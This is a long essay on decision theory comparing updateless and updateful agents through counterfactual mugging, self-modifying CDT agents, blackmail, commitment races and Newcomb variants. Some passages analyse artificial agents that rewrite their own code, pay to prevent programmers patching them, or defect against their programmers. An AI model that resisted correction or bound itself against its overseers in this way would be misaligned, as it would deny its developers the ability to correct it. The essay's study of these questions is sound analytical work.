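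An agent that permanently keeps one prior can still respond to evidence, as it did with Dai's urn. Demski and colleagues show where it stops responding, using a variant of Omega's game. Omega has a biased coin, and every possible bias is equally likely. The agent watches some demonstration tosses, then Omega tosses once more and asks for $10 on tails. On heads, Omega pays $100 if the agent would have paid on tails. (Demski and colleagues reverse heads and tails.) If Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstration it actually saw, the agent should pay as long as its estimated chance of tails on the final toss is below 10/11. It therefore pays after eight tails in eight tosses, when the chance is 9/10, but refuses after ten in ten, when the chance is 11/12. An updateful agent would make the same estimates, but would always refuse once it knew the final toss was tails.

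Omega could instead base the prize on how often the agent would pay across all the demonstrations it might have seen. The agent should then pay no matter which demonstration it sees, because being willing to pay after any one of them adds at least five times as much to the expected prize as it costs.

Soto doubts that real agents will freeze their priors. He sees them as collections of heuristics selected by evolution or training, and thinks what he calls slow-learning policy selection describes them better. In this model, a small agent that thinks only briefly recommends policies to a larger one, and revises its recommendations much more slowly than the larger agent learns. The larger agent might keep paying Omega for a long time, until the small one changed its mind. The combined agent isn't fully stable, but Soto believes no agent can have all the benefits of both updating and not updating.

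### The missing premise about authority

The argument from stability needs a further premise to show that an agent should pay on Wednesday even if it never committed to paying. One candidate is that the agent's point of view at a later time has no more authority than its point of view at the start. An agent that accepted this could not use what it knew on Tuesday to overrule what it would have thought best at the start.

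The premise is appealing partly because Son-of-CDT seems to apply a double standard. On Tuesday the agent arranges for its later self to follow Tuesday's policy whatever that self learns. Yet the agent is itself departing from the policy it would have chosen at the start, partly because of what it has learned since. If knowing more doesn't entitle the agent to depart from Tuesday's policy on Wednesday, it is hard to see why knowing more entitled it to depart from an earlier policy on Tuesday.

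A CDT agent can answer that it never claimed authority over its later self. It rewrote its code because this would have good effects, and its later self follows the policy because the code makes it do so. No earlier self had rewritten the agent's code, so the agent was free to choose on Tuesday and didn't need a principle about which self should defer to the other.

The premise is also too weak to support the conclusion. If no moment has more authority than any other, the agent's standpoint on Wednesday counts as much as its first one. DiGiovanni could accept this and still say that each self should act on its own evidence. The argument works only if the first standpoint prevails whenever the two conflict, and merely coming first doesn't seem to justify that.

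A better reason for deferring to an earlier standpoint is impartiality. Before the toss, the agent didn't know whether Omega would ask it for money or offer it some, so it gave weight to both possibilities. Demski and colleagues liken updateless decision theory to a utilitarianism that covers all the selves an agent might turn out to be. But the agent is impartial in this way at any moment before the toss, so impartiality is no reason to defer to the earliest moment in particular. Impartiality is also an ideal of fairness between possible selves, and an agent can be stable without accepting that ideal.

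### The mugging nobody prepared for

Chris Leong and Demski debated on LessWrong whether an agent has any reason to pay when it never had a chance to prepare. Leong accepted committing in advance to pay in future muggings, which he considered the easy part, but he wanted a reason to pay in the mugging the agent already faces. He observed that in Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as though it had committed finds that it was in effect committed all along, and gets the million. In the mugging, an agent that learns the coin came up tails would rather not have been committed, and if it refuses to pay, it finds that it was not committed.

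Demski answered that doing decision theory is a way of thinking ahead, because someone working out how to make decisions is working out how their future self should make them. From that standpoint, it is better to be an agent that pays. An EDT agent could instead ask which acts will have the highest expected value once each situation has arisen, but that is EDT's own standard, so the agent would endorse EDT. Demski thinks this test is circular, since any theory can pass a test that uses its own standard. He would have the agent ask which way of deciding does best by its present estimate.

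Leong thought Demski's reasoning was circular too. Paying does better on average only if the average includes the world where the coin fell heads, and they disagreed about whether to include it. Demski replied that judging by the present branch alone is also circular, because it assumes updateful reasoning. He added that the heads case is part of the problem's description, and that without it Omega would just be a stranger asking for $100. Leong answered that the description requires only that the coin could have fallen heads, not that heads is still possible.

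Leong also gave an example with higher stakes, in which the agent must lose a hand because this would have saved its life had the coin fallen the other way. He asked why a commitment the agent would have made, but didn't, should matter then. Demski compared this to sacrificing a hand to save someone who would have risked great harm to save you. That may be a good trade even if you never agreed to it beforehand. But the other person in this comparison exists and will die without help. Leong replied that the comparison wouldn't persuade an agent that doesn't care about its counterfactual selves.

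Demski defended paying but conceded that the case for it strongly supports accepting muggings only in general, with exceptions for a finite number that the agent already knows about when it considers the question. He thought an agent might reasonably refuse a few times before it settled on paying, and that only refusing forever would clearly be a mistake. This is close to the position of an EDT agent that has rewritten itself.

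Demski did argue for going further, on the grounds that agents come from evolution or design, and either process is hard to separate from thinking ahead. Only a designer who already knew how the coin had fallen would want to build an updateless agent that refuses to pay. But the agent still needs a reason to adopt the designer's standpoint, as it did in the Bomb case. Demski also warned that much of his argument breaks down for agents with limited reasoning ability, although he still thought it right to pay.

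### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Leong came to favour updateless reasoning for a different reason. He and another LessWrong contributor had each independently thought of a symmetrical version of Omega's game. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin and tells the agent the result. Either way, Omega asks for $100, then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

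| Policy | Gain if heads | Gain if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

The agent always does $100 better by refusing if what it would have done on the other result is held fixed. An updateful agent that reasons this way refuses on heads and would have refused on tails, so it gets nothing. A fully updateless agent compares the policies before considering the result and gets $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. Unlike in the standard mugging, the updateful agent has an ordinary regret on either result, because a commitment to pay would have left it $9,900 richer in the actual world.

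As with the transparent boxes, comparing whole policies isn't enough unless the agent also ranks them without using what it has observed. An agent that takes into account that the coin fell heads ranks paying only on tails highest, because that policy gives it $10,000 on heads, so it refuses to pay. It would also have refused if the coin had fallen tails, so it gets nothing.

Leong took the case to undermine the principle that an agent should consider only the branches consistent with what it knows. A commenter replied that an agent could pay here for an entirely selfish reason. It reasons in much the same way on heads and on tails, so if it pays now, it would probably have paid on the other result, and it can expect $10,000 in the actual world. An EDT agent can reason like this after learning how the coin fell. If c is the amount by which paying raises its probability that it would have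 paid on the other result, paying is worthwhile when

c × $10,000 > $100

which holds whenever c is above 1%. The claim that updateful agents get nothing is therefore true of CDT agents, and of others that treat the two choices as independent, but not of updateful agents in general.

Leong accepted that the correlation could explain why such an agent pays. He suggested having Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that an agent willing to pay on one result might not be willing to pay on the other. This weakens the correlation, but an EDT agent would still pay the $200 if doing so raised the probability that it would have paid on heads by more than 2%. The change would rule out the selfish explanation only if it left almost no correlation between the choices.

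Leong also accepted that paying in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma doesn't commit an agent to paying in the ordinary mugging. He thought the dilemma strengthened the case for paying in the mugging by removing the best objection, that an agent should not consider a branch it knows to be unreal. It does remove that objection in its most general form, but an agent can consider what it would have done in another branch without wanting to benefit anyone there. An agent that pays only when paying leaves it better off in the actual world will collect the $9,900 in the dilemma and still refuse to pay in the ordinary mugging.

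### Counting the same evidence twice

The case against updating in Paul Christiano's *EDT with updating double counts* doesn't depend on stability. An agent gives a mathematical statement X a 50% chance of being true. It consults a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and the calculator reports that X is true. Someone then offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. The agent should refuse, since it should now be only 99% confident in X.

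Christiano supposes that the universe contains a large number N of copies of the agent, all in the same position, and that the agent cares about their total winnings. If X is true, 0.99N of them see the calculator report "true". If X is false, only 0.01N do. The agent treats its decision as settling what all the copies with its observation will do. An EDT agent that first updates to 99% therefore calculates:

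0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ $0.88N

It accepts the bet, and would do so at odds of up to 9,801 to 1, as though it were 99.99% sure of X. If the agent keeps its original 50%, it gets a sensible answer:

0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ −$4.5N

The updating agent uses the calculator's report twice, first to raise its confidence in X and then to work out how many copies would be making the same bet. Christiano holds that an EDT agent can't stop counting its copies without giving up EDT, so it should drop the update instead. The result of the calculation would then match ordinary updating, without the agent needing to update before it began.

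A commenter worked out how to take money from an agent that counts twice. Two statements, Y₁ and Y₂, each have an independent 50% chance of being true. Half of the agent's copies try to prove one and half the other, and they succeed whenever the statement is true. A copy about to test Y₁ accepts a bet that pays $1.10 if only Y₁ is true and costs $1 if both are, because these outcomes are equally likely. After proving Y₁, it gives Y₂ a 50% chance. It then accepts a bet that pays $0.70 if both statements are true and costs $1.20 if only Y₁ is. It accepts because twice as many copies will be betting if both are true:

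0.5 × 2 × $0.70 − 0.5 × 1 × $1.20 = $0.10

Over the two bets, the agent loses $0.30 if both statements are true, loses $0.10 if only Y₁ is true, and breaks even if Y₁ is false, so it can never come out ahead. An agent that kept its original probabilities would turn down the second bet. Vince Conitzer had published an almost identical set of bets in 2017, for agents that learn from the colour of the room they wake up in.

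If Christiano is right, an EDT agent should use the probabilities it had before it observed anything, even if it never rewrote itself or made any commitment. If it cares about the $10,000 on heads, it would pay Omega on Wednesday even if it had known since Monday evening that the coin fell tails.

The argument doesn't affect a CDT agent, which counts only the effects of its own bet. With 99% confidence in X, it expects to lose about $9 and refuses the bet. One commenter on the post says that CDT without commitments needs to update to behave sensibly even in everyday cases. The result for EDT also depends on which copies' decisions the agent thinks its own decision settles. If it assumes that copies whose calculators report "false" will bet against X whenever it bets on X, it can update and still bet at the correct odds of 99 to 1.

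What the agent cares about matters even more. Christiano imagines two copies, A and B, living in separate worlds. If A presses a button, A loses $1 and B gains $2. Before they know which copy they are, both want A to press it. Once A knows that it is A, it will press only if it still cares about B. The copies would do well to agree beforehand to care about each other, but Christiano treats whether they do care as a question of values or identity. He also thinks it is unclear whether selfish agents should be updateless when they can see what is in Newcomb's boxes. An EDT agent that cares only about the self who sees tails can keep its original prior in Omega's game and still refuse to pay. Under that prior, paying costs that self an expected 0.5 × $100 = $50, and the $10,000 would go to someone else.

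## How much depends on when the agent modified itself

A CDT agent that rewrites itself will keep judging its choices from the standpoint of the moment it did so, and that moment may have been accidental. For example, a technician might have given the agent access to its own code on Tuesday because the office was closed on Monday. Critics of forward-only policies object that such a detail shouldn't determine whether the agent pays Omega years later.

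### Two machines and one predictor

Suppose a company runs the same CDT program on two machines, Early and Late. Both aim only to make money for the company. Early becomes able to rewrite itself at 7am and does so at once. Omega scans both machines at 8am. Late becomes able to rewrite itself at 9am and also does so at once. At 10am Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and at 11am it asks each machine for $100 on the usual terms. By then the machines have exchanged complete records, so each knows everything the other has observed.

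Early pays and Late refuses. At 7am the scan had not happened yet, so a policy of paying would earn Early $4,950 on average. At 9am Late could no longer affect what Omega had seen, so it calculated that the same policy would lose $50 on average. If the coin had landed heads, Early would have earned $10,000 and Late nothing.

Neither machine miscalculated, and someone who knew only their goals and their evidence about Omega's game could not tell which would pay. The result would be the same if Early had rewritten itself a minute before the scan and Late a minute after. Two EDT agents can differ in a similar way if one rewrites itself just before learning how the coin landed and the other just after. Arbital comments that for Son-of-CDT, the moment when the original agent produced its code is "a special moment of magical significance".

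People who think that only actual commitments count can answer that two neighbours may have the same goals and information, yet only one has to pay a builder on Friday, because only one signed a contract. Similarly, only Early installed code that makes it pay. If Schwarz is right that an agent that has bound itself no longer decides, then Early makes no decision at 11am, so the two machines are not answering the same question differently.

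The charge is harder to answer for anyone who offers Son-of-CDT as an account of what it is rational to do. They have to say that Early is right to pay and Late is right to refuse, and can justify the difference only by when each machine got access to its code. The comparison with a contract doesn't help much, because the builder has a claim on the neighbour who signed and a court might enforce it, whereas by 11am Early has no creditor and would suffer no penalty for refusing.

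### Blackmail with the original source code

An accident of timing would matter less if the agent could correct it later. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which a CDT agent could protect itself but doesn't.

An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher known for his honesty can use an agent's source code to predict perfectly what it will do. He has written a virus that would crash the market. After he deploys it, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he will deploy the virus only if he is confident the agent will pay.

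| What happens | Agent | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| No virus | $0 | $0 |
| Virus deployed, agent pays | −$100 million | +$100 million |
| Virus deployed, agent refuses | −$150 million | −$150 million |

Once the virus is in place, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher copies its code, it will make itself refuse to pay. The researcher will then see from the copied code that the agent won't pay, and he will leave it alone.

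In the version that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original source code. The agent knows this, and it has a chance to rewrite itself after the theft but before he decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and takes it into account. Let p be the probability that he deploys the virus. The CDT agent then compares:

Rewrite itself to refuse: expected loss = p × $150 million

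Leave its code alone: expected loss = p × $100 million

The agent uses the same p in both lines because nothing it does now can change the copy the researcher is studying. Rewriting therefore looks worse unless p is zero, when the two options tie. The researcher can work out from the original code that the agent will make this calculation, leave itself unchanged and pay when threatened. So he deploys the virus, and the agent loses $100 million.

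An agent that treated its choice and the copy's as one would set p to 0 in the first line and 1 in the second. It would rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher would foresee this, and the agent would lose nothing. An EDT agent would also rewrite itself to refuse if it acted before the threat arrived, since doing so would be strong evidence that the researcher had predicted a refusal.

The CDT agent might even pay to stop someone else from fixing the problem. If it is certain that the copy will remain a payer, it would believe that being patched to refuse would increase its own loss by $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to prevent the patch.

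Rewriting itself sooner wouldn't help the agent either, because the researcher works from the original code. Even a change made in the agent's first second wouldn't affect his copy. Only the programmers could have helped, because whatever they wrote would be in the copy too. This is one reason Soares and Fallenstein think programmers can't rely on a machine to correct its own decision theory.

The blackmail depends on the researcher not looking at the agent's current code. Suppose the agent thinks there is a chance s that he will inspect it before deciding, and is sure that he will otherwise rely on his old copy, which shows an agent that pays. Rewriting itself to refuse then has an expected cost of (1 − s) × $150 million, while staying as it is costs $100 million, so the agent will rewrite itself if s is above one-third. An agent that could publish its new code in time, and get the researcher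 to read it, would be safe from the blackmail.

### One general commitment for everyone

Most people have never had their minds copied, so they might avoid the problem by committing now. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied asks readers to commit, on a count of three, to whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this the great commitment and compares it to deciding in the evening to get up early, which can be enough to get a person out of bed. He leaves the details of what the commitment covers for later research.

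One reader objected that the commitment would cover only what a person learns after making it, because a commitment that also covered what they had already learned would look worse by the decision theory they hold at the time. The reader saw some advantage in this limit, since it avoids strange conclusions about agents controlling whether they exist. But it also excludes many counterfactual muggings, and the reader thought it made the theory inelegant.

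Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent that made such a commitment would turn into Son-of-CDT, not an FDT agent, and that Son-of-CDT "loses all precommitment races". For example, suppose two agents must divide $100, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. At 6am a rival studies a CDT agent's code and foresees that the agent will settle for whatever is left. At 6.30am the rival binds itself to demand $90. When the agent makes its commitment at 7am, it regards the rival's demand as fixed. Accepting $10 is better than getting nothing, so its commitment allows it to give in to this rival. If the rival had foreseen that the agent would refuse, it would have asked for less.

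Son-of-CDT loses to any rival that studied it and committed before 7am, but it can hold out against a rival that first studies it at 8am, so "all" is too strong.

Schmied replied that humans hardly face this problem, because nobody was predicting their earlier selves closely enough for it to matter. A predictor would have had to tell someone who was going to make the great commitment from someone who was going to adopt FDT, and Schmied finds this hard to imagine because the two are so similar. He thinks the same is probably true of nearly all agents when they realise they should commit.

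This seems right for most people most of the time. The impression a stranger formed of someone five years ago was probably too crude to depend on how that person would reason today. If it was too crude, even an FDT agent would have no reason to act on it, and the difference between FDT and Son-of-CDT would have no practical effect.

But how accurate a prediction needs to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose an aunt made her will last spring and left her nephew $1,000,000 because she judged that he would spend $1,000 looking after her old dog when she died. He doesn't know about the will. He makes his commitment in the summer, and she dies in the autumn. If he followed CDT when he committed, his commitment doesn't cover her judgement, since nothing he did in the summer could change it. Yet a policy of looking after the dog would have been worthwhile if it made her only about a tenth of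 a percentage point more likely to leave him the money. An aunt who had known him all his life could probably predict his behaviour that well without knowing any decision theory. In practice, his affection for her or the dog would probably decide whether he looked after it.

Schmied's reply also doesn't answer the reader who objected that the commitment covers only later discoveries. That objection concerns what people already knew when they committed, such as how Omega's coin fell, and it applies even if nobody had ever predicted what they would do.

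The great commitment also may not bind anyone very firmly. When a reader worried about being locked into something crazy, Schmied answered that people who found such an implication could decide they had never meant it. This makes the commitment safer to adopt but gives a predictor less reason to rely on it, because the predictor has to guess what the person will later decide it meant. Another reader was willing to pay a few hundred dollars because a past self would have wanted it, but not to burn to death in the Bomb case.

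Schmied's reply is much weaker for software. Developers often keep earlier versions of a program, and anyone who has one can run it and watch what it does. The researcher in Retro Blackmail can therefore see whether the agent pays without working out which decision theory it will adopt.

The predictors may also be the people who made the agent. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose they do whatever they expect the agent to do, and the payoffs are the same as in the authors' earlier example:

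Cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

Defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

Son-of-CDT defects if the programmers based their prediction on a version stored before the agent rewrote itself. The programmers will usually have foreseen this and will defect too. Predictions from a stored version become less accurate as the agent learns from experiences that nobody can reproduce. But as with the aunt, even a rough prediction can matter if the stakes are lopsided enough.

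### Racing to commit

If committing earlier gives an agent an advantage, every agent has a reason to hurry. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. In his view, such agents are both bullies and cowards, because they threaten others they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect.

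In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. The first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. If both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

*The Commitment Races problem* explains that being first depends mainly on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, rather than on clock time. Suppose one agent starts at dawn and spends the morning working out what its rivals will do. At noon a rival commits to demanding $90 without having thought about anyone else. If the first agent has foreseen this demand and hasn't yet committed, its best response is to accept $10. It would have done better to commit at dawn to demanding $50, provided the rival took account of that demand.

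Agents can therefore lose bargaining power by thinking, so they may commit before they understand their commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, they go to war.

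Two reasonable standards can conflict. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get. Those maximums are $100 for A and $50 for B, so A receives $66.67 and B receives $33.33. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to $116.67, and each regards the other as a bully.

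Kokotajlo argues that even an agent that later becomes advanced may not foresee this problem, because it is under pressure to commit from the beginning, when it is less wise than it will become. He says going updateless is like making many commitments at once, so it is especially tempting to do early and especially risky to get wrong. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way of binding himself. Schmied asks readers to make much the same resolution on the count of three, before they know what it includes.

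*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, suggested that a superintelligent agent could avoid simulating its rival until it had committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, leaving only the narrower claim that if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposed solution keeps the overlap from causing a disaster. Even without that flaw, two agents that avoided simulating each other could each commit to demanding $90.

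### Whether acting as if one had committed ends the race

A fully updateless agent doesn't need to rush to gain access to its own code and rewrite itself, because it can wait until it meets a rival and then work out which commitment would have been best at the start. One of Kokotajlo's readers described this as travelling back in logical time. If Late had been fully updateless, it would have behaved just like Early.

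The race can start again over what the agent counts as known at the start. If that includes the rival's commitment to demand $90, the best policy is to accept $10; otherwise, holding out may look better. An agent that starts out knowing less may therefore get more from its rivals, which gives designers a reason to build agents that choose their policies while they know little. Kokotajlo replied to his reader that an imagined earlier self will give in to bullies if it has too much of the agent's present knowledge, and will make foolish commitments if it has too little.

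Two fully updateless agents can also collide without either having hurried. Suppose each is deciding whether to demand $50 or $90. By its prior, a demand for $50 is certain to succeed, and the other agent will give way to a demand for $90 with probability c. Demanding $90 is the better policy if

c × $90 > $50

which is true when c is above 5/9. If both priors set c at 0.9, each agent expects $81 from demanding $90. Both make the demand and get nothing. Either could have chosen a policy of backing down on discovering that the other was committed. But an opponent that foresaw such a policy would have had less reason to give way, so by each agent's prior the stubborn policy can still look better.

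Yudkowsky rejects the idea that an updateless agent should fear learning things. He thinks updatelessness protects an agent from being harmed by information, because the agent can learn something without abandoning the policy it shares with its other possible selves. This is a good reply to the worry that thinking reduces bargaining power, as long as the agent has already settled its starting point. It doesn't prevent the collision over $90, which happens because each agent's prior is too optimistic about the other agent.

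Agents that reason alike have another reason not to race. If one agent's decision to commit quickly makes it much more likely that the other will too, each should compare what happens if both rush with what happens if both wait. In the example, rushing might leave both with nothing, and waiting might give each $50. A CDT agent ignores this connection because its decision to rush doesn't cause its rival to rush. An EDT or FDT agent can take it into account, whether or not it is updateless, but this helps only if the rival reasons similarly.

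When agents act as if they had committed earlier, an agent therefore gains no advantage by modifying itself first. But agents can still gain by treating fewer things as known, and their policies can still conflict.

### The accident of the original prior

A defender of Son-of-CDT can raise a similar objection to fully updateless agents. Two such agents can agree about everything that has happened and still disagree about whether to pay Omega, if their prior probabilities for heads were different enough. That difference might come only from a default setting that a programmer chose.

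In ordinary problems, different priors tend to matter less as evidence accumulates. Watching Omega's demonstration tosses can also make them matter less for two fully updateless agents, provided the prize depends only on what the agents would do after the demonstration they saw. But learning that the final toss came up tails can't make their different priors matter less, because neither agent uses that result to choose its policy.

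Every theory discussed here has the problem of depending on a prior. Son-of-CDT's probabilities at 7am came from a prior combined with whatever the agent had observed by then. Its behaviour also depends on when the agent rewrote itself. What the agent learned before 7am may have corrected a poor prior, which is an advantage in deals that depend on what it would have done had it seen different evidence. But in the same two hours it may also have lost deals that it would have been glad to make at 5am.

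A prior is also less arbitrary than a time of day. Programmers can defend one prior as sensible and reject another as absurd, even if they can't agree on which is best. On Dai's reading, an agent's probabilities partly express what it cares about, so two agents with different priors may simply have different preferences. Different preferences can't explain the difference between Early and Late, because they began with the same program, goals and probabilities.

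The two kinds of dependence also let different people exploit an agent. Anyone who keeps a copy of a CDT agent's original code can exploit the date on which it rewrote itself, as the researcher did. An old copy can't be used this way against a fully updateless agent, because that agent treats a prediction made from the copy as depending on its choice. A rival may still profit if the agent's prior treats the rival's demand as given.

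The charge of historical accident is therefore more damaging to Son-of-CDT, at least as a theory of how agents ought to choose. But a machine's original prior can also depend on a date. Suppose a company builds two fully updateless machines to the same design. It switches one on before Omega tosses its coin on Monday, and the other on Tuesday, after adding Monday's news, including the result of the toss, to that machine's prior. When Omega asks for $100 on Wednesday, the older machine pays. The newer one refuses because its prior gave heads no chance. Neither machine has rewritten itself, but switching one on a day later made the same difference as Late's two-hour delay.

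## Which earlier moment counts

The company's two updateless machines disagree because one started before Omega's toss and the other after. The advice to act as if you had committed at the earliest possible moment doesn't specify which moment that is. A person might count from first hearing about the problem, from first being able to plan, or from birth. A machine might count from the day its designer chose how it would make decisions, which was before anyone switched it on.

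The question is easy if the agent hears about the problem early enough. Schwarz found that students who favoured taking one box in Newcomb's problem argued that committing to one box would make the million likely. Many came to agree that the same argument supports leaving the $1,000 when the boxes are transparent. He thinks the argument is most convincing for people who know, before the predictor acts, that they will face the problem. Everyone else has to imagine committing before they had heard of it, and it is much less obvious how far back they should go.

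### Fisher's critical point

Gauthier holds that it is rational to act on the dispositions it is rational to have. Before an attack, a country may do best to be disposed to retaliate, because this deters attackers. After an attack, it may do better to be disposed not to retaliate. Gauthier's view therefore supports either disposition unless we specify when to compare them.

Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* identifies problems in Gauthier's formulation and develops another. Fisher compares dispositions at what he calls the critical point, which is the latest time before the choice at which the agent's dispositions would naturally take shape. An act is rational if it comes from the disposition that would have been best to have from then on. With c for the critical point and d for a disposition, and counting only causal effects, the rule is roughly:

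value of d = Σ U(o) × P(agent has d from c onwards □→ o)

In Newcomb's problem, Fisher puts the critical point before the agent visits the predictor. A disposition at that point to take one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, a disposition not to smoke would not affect the lesion, so the agent smokes.

Fisher thinks intuitions about examples like these give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality. The critical point fits that argument well, because people often call a choice irrational to change how someone will choose next time.

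### A snapshot from before birth

Yudkowsky thought Fisher was moving towards timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's own forerunner of FDT, but had not quite reached it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes the theory as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. An agent that follows this theory never has to look for a critical point.

His objection to Fisher uses a case from Gary Drescher. Suppose the universe is deterministic and Omega took a complete snapshot of it a billion years ago. Omega works out from the snapshot whether a person will take one box, and fills the opaque box accordingly. That person's dispositions formed in childhood, too late to affect the snapshot. Whatever the box holds, a disposition to take both is therefore worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both boxes. Yet people who take one box in this problem usually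 leave with a million dollars, just as they do when Omega examines them in person.

Fisher could avoid this result by using timeless decision theory to compare dispositions, instead of comparing their causal effects. Yudkowsky replied that an agent using timeless decision theory would take one box anyway, so the critical point would add nothing. He also asked why Fisher's theory should judge only dispositions to act, and not also dispositions for choosing dispositions. In his view, Fisher had picked one standpoint to govern the agent's choices, which is close to precommitment.

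Fisher must also explain why an agent should act on a good disposition if it is still free to choose. A defender of Fisher answered that someone who breaks a promise when keeping it becomes costly never had the disposition to keep promises. But this doesn't help an agent that is still deciding and can't yet tell which disposition it has.

### Moving the critical point earlier

The defender answered Drescher's case by moving the critical point. Fisher says it must come before anything settles what is in the opaque box, so if Omega used a snapshot from before the agent's birth, the critical point belongs before the snapshot. No agent existed then, but the universe already had tendencies that would eventually produce the agent's dispositions. The defender was willing to go back to the beginning of time if necessary, but thought such cases had little practical importance. A later critical point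 would save effort, since an agent with limited resources can't search all of space and time for decisions correlated with its own.

Critics complained that Fisher offers only informal guidance on where to put the critical point. In Drescher's case, two parts of that guidance conflict. The critical point should be a natural opportunity to shape the agent's dispositions, which puts it in childhood, but it should also come before Omega's prediction, which puts it more than a billion years earlier. The agent takes both boxes if the first requirement has priority and one box if the second does. Someone who chooses between the requirements based on the answers they give is no longer using the theory to decide.

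Moving the critical point earlier may also give the agent a reason not to smoke in the smoking case, where Fisher wanted it to smoke. To evaluate tendencies the universe had before the agent existed, the agent has to compare universes that would produce a smoker with universes that would produce a non-smoker. The lesion is less likely to develop in the second kind, so the agent would have the same sort of reason not to smoke as it has to take one box. Fisher could insist on changing the agent's disposition while holding the lesion fixed, but a billion years ago there was no agent whose disposition could be changed.

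Fisher's theory gives definite answers in most dealings between people if the critical point stays at the time when dispositions actually form. For example, a traveller brought up to keep promises had that disposition long before the driver looked at him. If the critical point can instead be placed before any prediction, the theory gives much the same answers as an updateless theory and needs a separate account of which correlations matter.

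### A coin that fell a thousand years ago

An exchange on LessWrong produced a more modest proposal. One participant considered themselves committed to paying in counterfactual muggings, having thought about time travel a couple of years earlier. Another asked whether it would matter if Omega had tossed the coin a thousand years ago and only now asked for the money. The first replied that it wouldn't, because only the time of learning about the mugging matters. On this proposal, the agent judges its policy from just before it learns that it faces the problem, and needn't go back to its birth or earlier.

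The proposal works well if Omega describes the game and announces the result together. Just before Omega speaks, the agent gives heads an even chance, even though the coin landed a thousand years ago. If the agent also treats Omega's prediction as depending on its policy, a policy of paying has the usual expected value of $4,950.

But the agent may learn the result before it learns about the game. Suppose a medieval chronicle records that the coin fell tails, and the agent read it at school. Just before Omega explains the game, the agent already knows the result, so a policy of paying looks certain to lose $100. Someone who never read the chronicle pays, and someone who did refuses. If the chronicle were wrong one time in a hundred, the reader would pay too, but only just:

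0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1

It is also hard to say when someone has learned that they face the problem. A person who reads Nesov's post and then the chronicle knows about this kind of game before learning the result. If knowing about the game counts as learning of the problem, this person pays, whereas someone who read the two in the opposite order refuses. If it doesn't count, both refuse, and anyone who expects to meet Omega has a reason not to read old chronicles before then. The proposal doesn't require imagining a self from before birth, but whether an agent pays can still depend on the order in which it reads things.

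### Predictions that decide whether the agent exists

A prediction can determine whether an agent is created, not only what a box contains. In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a post by LessWrong contributor HonoreDB, Omega offers someone two boxes, each containing $100. The person may take both or only Box B. Omega adds that a god called Prometheus created this person from a blueprint, using only blueprints for people he expected to take just Box B. His predictions were very accurate but not perfect.

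Every cut-off within the person's life comes too late to favour taking one box, because from any of them the person already exists and the second box is worth $100. From before Prometheus chose, the comparison is different. Suppose he was right 99% of the time, the person's life is worth v dollars, and never having existed counts as zero. The two policies are then worth:

Take Box B: 0.99 × (v + $100)

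Take both boxes: 0.01 × (v + $200)

Taking Box B is better as long as v is above about −$99, which is true of anyone whose life is worth living.

Some readers said they already knew they existed. HonoreDB replied that the same reasoning would make them take both boxes in the transparent-box problem, where they already know the million is there. Another reader thought that an agent following a consistent theory would take one box because it would have precommitted to doing so if it could have, before anything settled whether it would exist.

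Nate Soares, who wrote the paper on FDT with Yudkowsky, has an argument about the hitchhiker that also supports taking one box here. He argues that if the driver misread the traveller, the traveller should keep the money. If she read the traveller correctly, it is impossible to be in town and refuse to pay, so a traveller who imagines refusing should imagine dying in the desert. Likewise, if Prometheus predicted correctly, a person who takes both boxes was never born. Carlsmith wondered whether a traveller in town could refuse and thereby be in the case where the driver was wrong. Soares answered that the traveller doesn't control the driver's accuracy.

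The main argument for taking both boxes is that anyone who can reason about the boxes has already passed Prometheus's test. Among the people who exist, those who take both boxes get $200 and the rest get $100. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* distinguishes a rewarded disposition from a reasonable act, and that distinction applies here, with existence as the reward.

In a commenter's more vivid version, Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. If he is right 99.99% of the time, about 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for every one who takes the money. The commenter would take the money, already knowing which sort of person they were. Judged from before Prometheus chooses whom to create, mutilation is the better policy if life afterwards would be worth more than about one ten-thousandth of life with the million, but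 nobody who exists gains anything by mutilating themselves.

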